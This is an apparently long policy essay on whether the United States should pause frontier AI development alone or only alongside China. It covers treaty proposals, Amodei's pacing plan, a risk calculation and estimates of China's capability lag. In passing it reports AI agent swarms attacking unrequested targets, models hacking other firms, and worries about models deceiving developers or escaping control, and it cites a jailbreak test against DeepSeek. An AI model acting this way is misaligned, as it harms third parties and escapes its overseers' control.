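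Advocates can answer that nobody knows where the dangerous point is. *Pause For Thought* concedes this about the plan to stop at the last moment, and adds that the leader may not know the size of its lead either. A company might notice that it had passed the dangerous point and carry on, or it might not notice. By the sponsors' account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one of the summer's breaches. This reply meets the objection, but it accepts losing some of the lead in order to stop in time. Someone who trusts a future government to detect the danger and halt the companies should prefer to wait.

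A pause might also relax the race. China might pause too because it saw less need to hurry, or it might pull so far ahead that it had more time for caution than either country has now. Opponents accept that either could happen but think both unlikely. The second would also require Chinese laboratories to use the extra time for safety, and few people in Washington would want to rely on that.

### A country that has already stopped has less to trade

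Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, manages the administration's relationship with China on AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he said that the two countries could hold useful talks "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted the talks would happen if China had the same lead. Anthropic also thinks engagement on safety is most promising when America has a large advantage.

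The leverage argument is that China would make concessions to slow a rival that is ahead. It might accept inspectors or limits on its own laboratories in return for an American halt. If Congress imposed the halt first, China would get what it wanted without conceding anything. Representative Guthrie complained, as the previous section reported, that nobody should expect China to reciprocate out of admiration. If the leverage argument is right, a unilateral halt would also remove one of China's selfish reasons to reciprocate.

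Some treaty advocates compare an AI pause to nuclear disarmament. They support negotiated cuts, and would accept a modest unilateral reduction that left a deterrent in place. But they would not want NATO to destroy its whole arsenal at once and leave itself open to extortion by Russia and China. They think an American pause that lasted until China caught up would be closer to destroying the arsenal, because it would give up so much of the American lead. The comparison fits current frontier systems, which have military uses, better than it fits an uncontrollable superintelligence, which would be useless as a deterrent to a country that understood what it was.

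Casar claims that guardrails at home would prove American sincerity. That does not answer Bessent's point about incentives, because a sincere government can still have nothing that the other side needs.

Advocates can argue more convincingly that a country that has paused still has leverage. It can offer to stay paused, threaten to resume if negotiations fail, or trade access to chips, which the Sanders–Casar bill would keep under export control. These arguments are stronger for the temporary pause than for the permanent ban, which only another act of Congress could lift. They also weaken the argument that restraint shows sincerity through sacrifice, because a halt that is easier to reverse preserves more leverage but is weaker evidence of sincerity.

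Its lead also gives the United States no leverage in a negotiation unless it is willing to give some of that lead up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. For their November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither measure requires either country to slow down. So far the administration has mostly treated its lead as something to keep rather than bargain with.

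### Military and cyber strength suffer

Frontier models are general-purpose, so a law that pauses them also pauses their military uses. Bessent said on 8 September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that America's large defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

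Anthropic describes how China might gain a military advantage. Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces, and the army already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A country that builds a model with a new military ability could deploy it within weeks, leaving a rival little time to respond.

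The clearest example is in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. It would be just as useful to an attacker. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. On this argument, being first matters because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before an attacker has the same tool.

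Bessent has made a cruder version of the point, saying that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. His claim about attacks is hard to reconcile with the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged, in which American models hacked other firms, but his advice about defence does not depend on it.

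Supporters of a pause can reply that defenders could keep the models they have and build narrower ones. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) proposes moving investment from general systems to defensive technology and "tool AI", meaning AI for particular tasks. This would protect a good deal, because a specialised program for finding software bugs might need far less computing power than the bill's threshold, and the pause would not switch off existing services.

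But the best bug-finder in Anthropic's example was a general frontier model. A pause would leave American defenders with existing models of this kind while Chinese attackers improved theirs, unless the law exempted defensive work. Any exemption would have to cover models that can also be used for attacks, and a laboratory could use it to continue much of the research the law was supposed to stop. This may be the hardest objection to the pause to answer by drafting the law better, though it is much weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence.

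### If someone can control it, it matters who

Bessent told a House committee in September that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anthropic gives the reasoning behind this view. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch, censor and arrest others, and those people can refuse. AI might do the work instead. Chinese security agencies have already used facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale in Xinjiang, and more capable systems would make repression cheaper and more thorough. A government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation might be impossible to remove.

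Casar's argument that the race has no winner is a complete answer if superintelligence cannot be controlled, but it fails if control is possible. It also fails for weaker systems, which governments can plainly control well enough to use for surveillance. Governments could do much of what Anthropic fears with such systems.

A more direct reply is that the danger extends beyond China. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that the biggest threat from AI was that it would concentrate power in dictators or corporations, because AI systems might serve them more loyally than people do. An American president or company that controlled a superintelligence would not need human enforcers either. This weakens the assumption that an American victory would be safe, but it doesn't show that it would be as bad as a Chinese one. Elections, courts and a free press give Americans some protection, at least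 until someone has an AI powerful enough to let them ignore those institutions.

Some opponents think a superintelligence under authoritarian control would be almost as bad as one that nobody controls. They will therefore accept a considerable risk of losing control to prevent authoritarian control. Trump hardly has to weigh the two dangers, because he thinks the risk of losing control is small.

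### Less careful developers inherit the frontier

*Pause For Thought* warns that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to comply with a pause, so a badly enforced one would hurt them and reward everyone else. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad, where governments might not detect them. She also thought that the least cautious researchers would work for companies in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. Those countries would then set the standards for the most advanced systems.

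Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese safety standards are lower. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, used a common method of getting round models' refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can remove the developer's safeguards.

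These figures are mostly about misuse. A model could refuse to help a terrorist and still deceive its developers, or answer every malicious question without tending to escape their control. So the figures support the claim that Chinese leadership in AI would put dangerous tools in more hands, but they are much weaker evidence about whose superintelligence would be more likely to run out of control.

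Advocates can point out that the summer's breaches involved companies that present themselves as careful. They can also point out that, unlike a voluntary pause, the Sanders–Casar bill would bind reckless American companies as well as cautious ones and threaten their executives with prison. That would largely keep less cautious developers from taking the lead inside the United States, but it wouldn't stop laboratories in China or researchers who join them. Letting those laboratories take the lead would do serious harm if caution at the frontier makes a real difference to whether humanity keeps control, but little harm if no developer is anywhere near careful enough.

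### Medicine, science and the economy lose the benefits

ITIF mainly objects that Americans would miss out on the benefits of more capable systems, which it says could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. It would rather see safety research and testing continue alongside development. Current investment is also at stake. Feng put investment in data centres at about $1 trillion for the fiscal year and described AI as one of the things propping up the economy. Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in a September post that Sargent discusses in *Transcript*.

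*Pause For Thought* estimates a chance of about 20 per cent that AI destroys the world, but a better than even chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century, perhaps because of engineered diseases. These are guesses, and the paper does not conclude from them that AI should go faster. Short, well-chosen pauses could still be worthwhile. But if the guesses are even roughly right, giving up advanced AI for good would itself be dangerous.

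Casar says he wants to halt only the most advanced AI systems, and only until a safety agency exists, MeriTalk reported. People would keep the tools they have, and Sharpe's tool AI could continue to produce new medicines. This is a reasonable answer for a pause of a year or two, which would delay most of the benefits, not eliminate them, although some patients could miss a treatment they needed during that time. It is less convincing for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would give up any benefits that only a superintelligence could provide. Supporters of the ban have to argue, as many do, that those benefits are not worth the risk.

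Stopping AI development means losing its benefits, whether or not other countries also stop. A treaty would not provide the medicines that were lost, so on this ground ITIF would have just as much reason to oppose a ban that China had signed.

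## Positions in between, and where the sides part

Many people who fear both superintelligence and a Chinese lead want some limits on AI now and others only after more countries agree. They sort the limits mostly by what a country would lose if it alone adopted them.

### ControlAI separates superintelligence from its precursors

Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, accept the self-interest argument for a unilateral ban on superintelligence, but would restrict its precursors only by international agreement, because a country that gave those up would lose something of value. Armies have used AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, biologists have made large advances with the program AlphaFold, and AI now does most software development tasks, by Leahy and Alfour's account. They call a one-sided ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament", because it would weaken America in the hope that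 its adversaries would follow.

They also think such a ban would fail to stop superintelligence. Besides moving abroad, companies could spend the money on better algorithms to get more out of their existing data centres. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall presumably comes from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms, but either way a fixed budget buys far more than it did.

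Leahy and Alfour instead propose an agreement whose terms bind only once a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first. Members would verify each other's compliance and put pressure on countries that broke the rules or stayed out. For example, they could refuse to export to a country that built data centres above an agreed size, or impose sanctions on one that put general-purpose AI in charge of military command. Leahy and Alfour also think countries have a right to defend themselves, presumably including by force, against a state that pursues superintelligence.

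The weak point is the time before the agreement starts. A government enforcing the ban would have to stop some projects before they produced a superintelligence, which would mean restricting precursors after all. The distinction between a superintelligence and its precursors is clear enough for describing what a country can safely give up, but much less clear as a rule for an inspector visiting a laboratory.

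### MIRI's international agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what a treaty might contain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and they consider the danger as grave as he does, but they do not think one country can deal with it alone. They estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If America and China both paused but had no means of enforcing the pause elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

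In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, where each has a veto. Members prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. People can keep using models that predate the agreement, but further training of any such model cannot exceed 10^23 operations.

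To check this, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group that stayed just under the chip limit would struggle to train a forbidden model in secret.

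The draft also restricts research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years, and eventually somebody could train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. A limit on compute alone therefore gets weaker every year unless governments keep lowering it or stop the research that undermines it.

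The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when researchers have a years-long record of solving AI control problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

These positions ask much less of a government before other countries sign. They want it to find out where AI chips are, fund research on chips that can report their location and use, and keep the supply of advanced chips within a small group of countries. They also want it to set up a team to assess new models, and they want laboratories to tell officials privately about important advances. Finally, they want the government to open hotlines with China and avoid anything that would make an agreement harder, such as building secret data centres. The alert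 system for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is similar to the proposed hotlines.

These measures would make a later halt possible, though none would itself stop a training run. Most would also be useful to a government that never intended to halt. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible sequence, as a scenario rather than a recommendation. In it, America and China begin with joint declarations and shared information, then give notice of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them, and only after that do they bring the agreement into force.

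Someone who wants to act first can object that laboratories may not wait for an agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes an agreement harder, because chips spread and governments may start building secret facilities. They also argue for stopping well before AI becomes dangerous, since nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. These are reasons to pause during the negotiations as well as after them, but Scher and colleagues don't draw that conclusion because they think a halt must cover all countries to be effective.

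### Executives who would slow down if others did

Hassabis and Amodei made their conditional offers to slow down in January and February 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Such an offer commits a company to little while the condition looks unlikely to be met, and no single company can meet it. That February, Amodei's company, Anthropic, also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

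In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

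His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check how it trains and safeguards its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal difficulties, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals, and thinks governments would have to help.
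- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan would not halt training. It would give companies longer to test and correct their models before moving on.

In the middle step, the democracies would slow down before China had agreed to anything. But Amodei opposes slowing alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the meantime, he wants to hold those laboratories back with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against theft and distillation. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. The two governments could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps work up to a limit on how fast AI systems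 improve themselves.

So Amodei seems willing to slow down at home on the condition that America stays comfortably ahead, whether or not China agrees to anything. Anthropic's revised pledge has the same form. Hassabis's condition is different because it requires other countries and companies to pause too. America could meet Amodei's condition by itself if export controls worked well enough. But a government that kept to it would never let China catch up, and China would have to accept limits while it was behind. Under the leverage argument, that is how a good negotiation works, but Beijing may disagree.

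In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the same essay, he proposed federal legislation with mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These rules would bind American companies, and he evidently thinks the American lead is large enough to allow them.

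The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. Only the first of Amodei's three reasons against a pause depends on China. If the other two are enough for him, Chinese participation would not change his mind about a pause, and his condition that China take part applies only to slowing down. The question is also worth asking anyone who cites China in response to a proposed ban, because the answer shows whether they would support a ban that China joined or oppose one regardless.

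Other executives welcomed the September essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping a model from customers may prevent misuse, but it does little about a model that escapes its developers during testing. It would also not slow the use of AI to build better AI, which was half of Amodei's case.

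Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that companies will slow down on their own. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even if scientific rivals may be able to, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the market ahead of very large share offerings. Binding domestic rules would solve the problem of commercial rivalry between Western companies, whatever China did.

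### Cheap rules now and a mutual pause later

The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, who insists that almost nobody wants America to pause alone, describes a pause that America and China would prepare now and start later. They would build ways to monitor each other's data centres and agree on red lines, the events that would trigger the pause. They would also agree on green lines, the methods of control that somebody would have to demonstrate before the pause ended. People could keep using existing models throughout. Neither country would give up any progress until a red line was crossed.

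Scott Alexander, who wrote the dialogue, has also tried to estimate how much safety rules would add to AI developers' costs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guesses the tests might cost a company $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would add more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent. He allows perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

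Alexander puts America's advantage over China in compute at about ten to one, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. A 2 per cent handicap would reduce the ratio to about 9.8 to one. If compute grows at a steady rate, America would lose roughly three to six days of its lead. Some of the rules might lengthen the lead, because laboratories that guard their models against escape also guard them against Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

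This is a good answer to people who say that any safety rule will lose the race, but the 1 per cent figure applies only to rules that let companies keep training models while testing them. Under a ban or pause, American companies would not train the models, and the lead would shrink by up to a month for every month that China carried on. A six-month pause could therefore shrink America's lead by thirty or more times as much as the rules Alexander assessed.

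He also points out that a mutual pause could favor China. America is mainly building AI systems, while China is working to catch up in chips. If a treaty stopped both from training models but let China keep improving its chips, China would be in a better position when the treaty ended than when it began. Alexander thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chip development, compensate America in some other way, or be delayed five to ten years until both countries were at the same stage. If America stopped by itself, China could improve both its chips and its models.

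### Ways to soften a domestic ban

Legislators could also write conditions into a national law without waiting for a treaty. The simplest condition is an expiry date. A ban that expires after, say, two years unless Congress renews it limits the damage if its supporters turn out to be wrong about China. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would instead last until Congress voted to lift it. Because a divided Congress often does nothing, this choice of default could matter more than the wording of the ban.

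A fixed end date may arrive before anyone has learned to control the systems, and companies could stockpile chips and plans for the day the law lapses. Chinese officials could also decide to wait for it to expire. The MIRI draft avoids these problems by keeping the agreement in force and holding a review conference every three years. Another option is green lines, which tie the end of a pause to something researchers have achieved, but the pause becomes permanent if nobody ever meets them.

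The ban could also include a clause that lifts it if China passes a threshold, such as training a model as capable as America's best. This would reassure people who fear that America would keep the ban even as China overtook it. It might also discourage China from racing, since a Chinese laboratory that passed the threshold would free its American rivals to resume the banned work.

The threshold would have to come early enough to preserve some of America's lead. Suppose that America stops with an eight-month lead, China keeps up its usual pace, and American laboratories need two months to restart. If the ban lifts when China is two months short of the level at which America stopped, the lead will be gone by the time the laboratories restart. Lifting it when China is five months short would preserve a three-month lead, but the ban would last only three months. Somebody would also have to detect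 when China reached the threshold, which is fairly easy if Chinese companies publish their best models and very hard if the army keeps them secret.

Such a clause suits a pause on frontier models much better than a ban on superintelligence. By the self-interest argument, letting American companies build superintelligence because China was about to would make no sense. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might still be tempted, and expect that governments may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft lets a country leave on 12 months' notice, but the country would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage the work or, as a last resort, attack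 the facilities. These terms are meant to prevent a country from winning the race by leaving, whereas a clause that lifts the ban deliberately keeps that possibility open.

A law could also take effect only once named allies had passed their own. That would leave companies fewer places to move to and bring in the Netherlands and Taiwan, the homes of ASML and TSMC. Together, these countries could slow Chinese laboratories in a way an American law alone could not. This version of acting first is closest to Amodei's coordination among democracies, although he wants them to limit the pace of development, not stop it.

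Waiting for allies takes time, and any government whose consent is needed can delay or weaken the law. The United States could instead legislate at once and use access to American chips to persuade other governments to follow, as Sanders's data-centre bill would. Neither approach gets China to stop, and the choice between them affects only how long a Western halt could last before China caught up and how much pressure the West could apply in the meantime.

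### An illustration of where the sides part

A small calculation helps to show which disagreements matter most. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are not estimates of anything. It uses four quantities:

- *w* is the chance of catastrophe if the West builds superintelligence first.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if China builds it first.
- *q* is the chance that China builds it during a Western ban.
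- *d* is the loss from Chinese dominance, as a share of the loss from catastrophe.

Count the loss from catastrophe as 1, and assume that without a ban the West certainly builds first. The expected loss without a ban is then *w*. With a ban, nothing happens unless China builds. If it does, there is a catastrophe with chance *c*, and otherwise China dominates the world, at a cost of *d*. Acting first therefore does better when

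*q* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *d*) < *w*

Someone very worried about control might set *w* at 0.25, *c* at 0.35 and *d* at 0.3. The bracket is then 0.545, and acting first does better if *q* is below about 46 per cent. For someone less worried, with *w* at 0.05, *c* at 0.10 and the same *d*, *q* has to be below about 14 per cent. The table shows how these limits change with different views of Chinese dominance.

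| Loss from Chinese dominance (*d*) | Limit on *q* if *w* = 0.25, *c* = 0.35 | Limit on *q* if *w* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loss) | 71% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 14% |
| 1 (as bad as catastrophe) | 25% | 5% |

The value of *d* matters more to the less worried person. When *d* is 0.3, dominance accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss that person expects if China builds first, but only about a third of the loss the more worried person expects. People who think the risk of losing control is small are therefore arguing mainly about geopolitics. If *w* and *c* are both close to 1, as Leahy and Alfour believe, *d* hardly matters and the self-interest argument holds at almost any value of *q*.

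People who agree about *w* can still disagree about a ban. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, and Yoshua Bengio, who supports a prohibition, at 20 per cent. Neither was estimating *w* exactly, because neither assumed that the West builds first. But Amodei's view of the size of the danger is much closer to the campaigners' than to President Trump's. He differs from the campaigners in thinking that careful developers can make *w* very small, and in how much he fears an authoritarian state building first.

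That fear may be exaggerated. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also asks why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of those matter, we should assume that America would still control it. This suggests that *d* and *w* may rise together, because a system strong enough to let one country dominate the world is probably also harder to control. It is therefore difficult to defend a very high *d* alongside a very low *w*.

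The calculation leaves out the benefits of superintelligence, and including them would weaken the case for a ban. Suppose a superintelligence under Western control would bring a gain one tenth as large as the loss from catastrophe, and a Chinese one would bring the West nothing. The more worried person would then support the ban only if *q* were below about 32 per cent. The less worried person would oppose the ban even if China were certain not to build, because the expected gain would outweigh the expected loss.

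The calculation also leaves out three considerations that favour a ban. China might build superintelligence first even without a ban, which would make carrying on less attractive. A ban would buy time that researchers could use to reduce *c*. And Americans who controlled a superintelligence might abuse it.

The calculation also compares a ban only with carrying on, so it doesn't directly cover an agreement with China. Someone who thinks *q* is well above the limit could support MIRI's proposal as a way to lower *q*. A ban could itself change *q*, by encouraging China to stop or giving it a reason to hurry.

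*q* also depends on how long the ban lasts. China is much less likely to build superintelligence during a six-month pause than during a permanent ban. Someone could therefore support the pause and oppose the permanent ban without changing their mind about *w*, *c* or *d*.

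## Whose laboratories create the frontier risk

The chance that China builds superintelligence during a Western ban depends partly on how far its laboratories trail Western ones when the ban begins. That gap also bears on the advocates' claim that the nearest danger comes from Western laboratories.

The strongest models are American. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's ranking with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta came between them. Such rankings change with every release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September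 because American companies had released newer models.

### How many months behind

A lag in months is more useful here than a rank because it gives a first estimate of how long a Western halt could last before China caught up. Researchers estimate the lag by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)), so it should solve half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to computer security, software engineering, natural science,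 abstract reasoning and mathematics.

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of two months. The choice of tests seems to explain most of the difference between the two estimates. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro and OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 per cent, so those problems could show little difference between them. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent.

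A private test is usually the better guide, because a developer cannot train a model on its questions, even by accident. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar discrepancy. The Chinese company Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, while CAISI judged its overall ability to be on a par with that of an OpenAI model from the previous December.

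Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open-weight models were Chinese. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, so the study may slightly overstate how far they trail closed models. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

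Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It also compares open with closed models, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. In May the distinction made little difference, since the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. But Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, in which case a comparison of only open models would overstate China's lag.

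Epoch has since measured newer models, and it lists the results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured, and when (2026) | Models behind the frontier | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
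| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open models | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation comes from what each body tested and some from when it tested. The lag grows whenever an American company releases a much stronger model and shrinks when a Chinese company responds with a stronger model of its own. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by July China had been catching up at hacking. AISI added that this did not mean open models would soon match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

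Joint tests soon afterwards suggested that they had not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, the leading American models found a way to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

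However, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, against 83.4 for the American leader, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap had been 9 per cent in May. This is weaker evidence than the estimates in months, since a small difference in score can correspond to a long delay. V4 Pro was only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but 34 points behind on CAISI's private test. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because American companies have made distillation harder and Washington has tightened its chip rules. That is a forecast in the trade press, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its scoring in a way that hurt Chinese models.

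Six to nine months seems a fair working range for the end of 2026, with the lower end better supported. The range applies mostly to models that outsiders could test. Laboratories in both countries may have stronger models they have not shown anyone.

### Who has the chips

The American lead in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, or about 92 per cent of the two countries' combined total. Scott Alexander's rough ratio of ten to one, from the previous section, gives 91 per cent. Both figures are estimates rather than counts of installed chips, and Anthropic campaigns for the restrictions that the first one assumes.

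Anthropic also cites an analysis of company plans that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison understates what Chinese laboratories can use. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, reports in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that Chinese-made chips accounted for 41 per cent of sales in China in 2025, and Huawei for about half of those. He also lists smuggled chips and computing power abroad among the ways Chinese laboratories have kept up.

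American companies also lead in spending. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company's planned annual spending is about nine times Alibaba's.

Chinese laboratories are less far behind than their much smaller supply of compute would suggest. Chan attributes this to scarcity, which has pushed them to economise, for example by designing models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, and to their distilling of American models. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative. Kimi K2.5 would therefore have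 fallen below the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and an American company could have trained it during the bill's pause.

Compute may matter more as laboratories use AI to do AI research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers at once. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, American laboratories are probably further ahead in reaching it than China's lag of six to nine months suggests.

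Much of the American advantage depends on allies. ASML in the Netherlands does not sell its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese factories make their best chips with older equipment, which wastes more chips and costs more. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but that it is probably years from commercial use. American companies also rely on suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

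Allied laboratories matter less at present, except for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Epoch lists it as American because it belongs to Google. An American law could bind Google, and a British law would apply directly to DeepMind's researchers in London. France has Mistral, and the American start-up Safe Superintelligence opened an office in Tel Aviv, but no French or Israeli model leads any of the comparisons above. Allied laboratories would become more important if the United States stopped alone, because researchers and investors who wanted to continue would need somewhere to go.

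### The incidents of 2026

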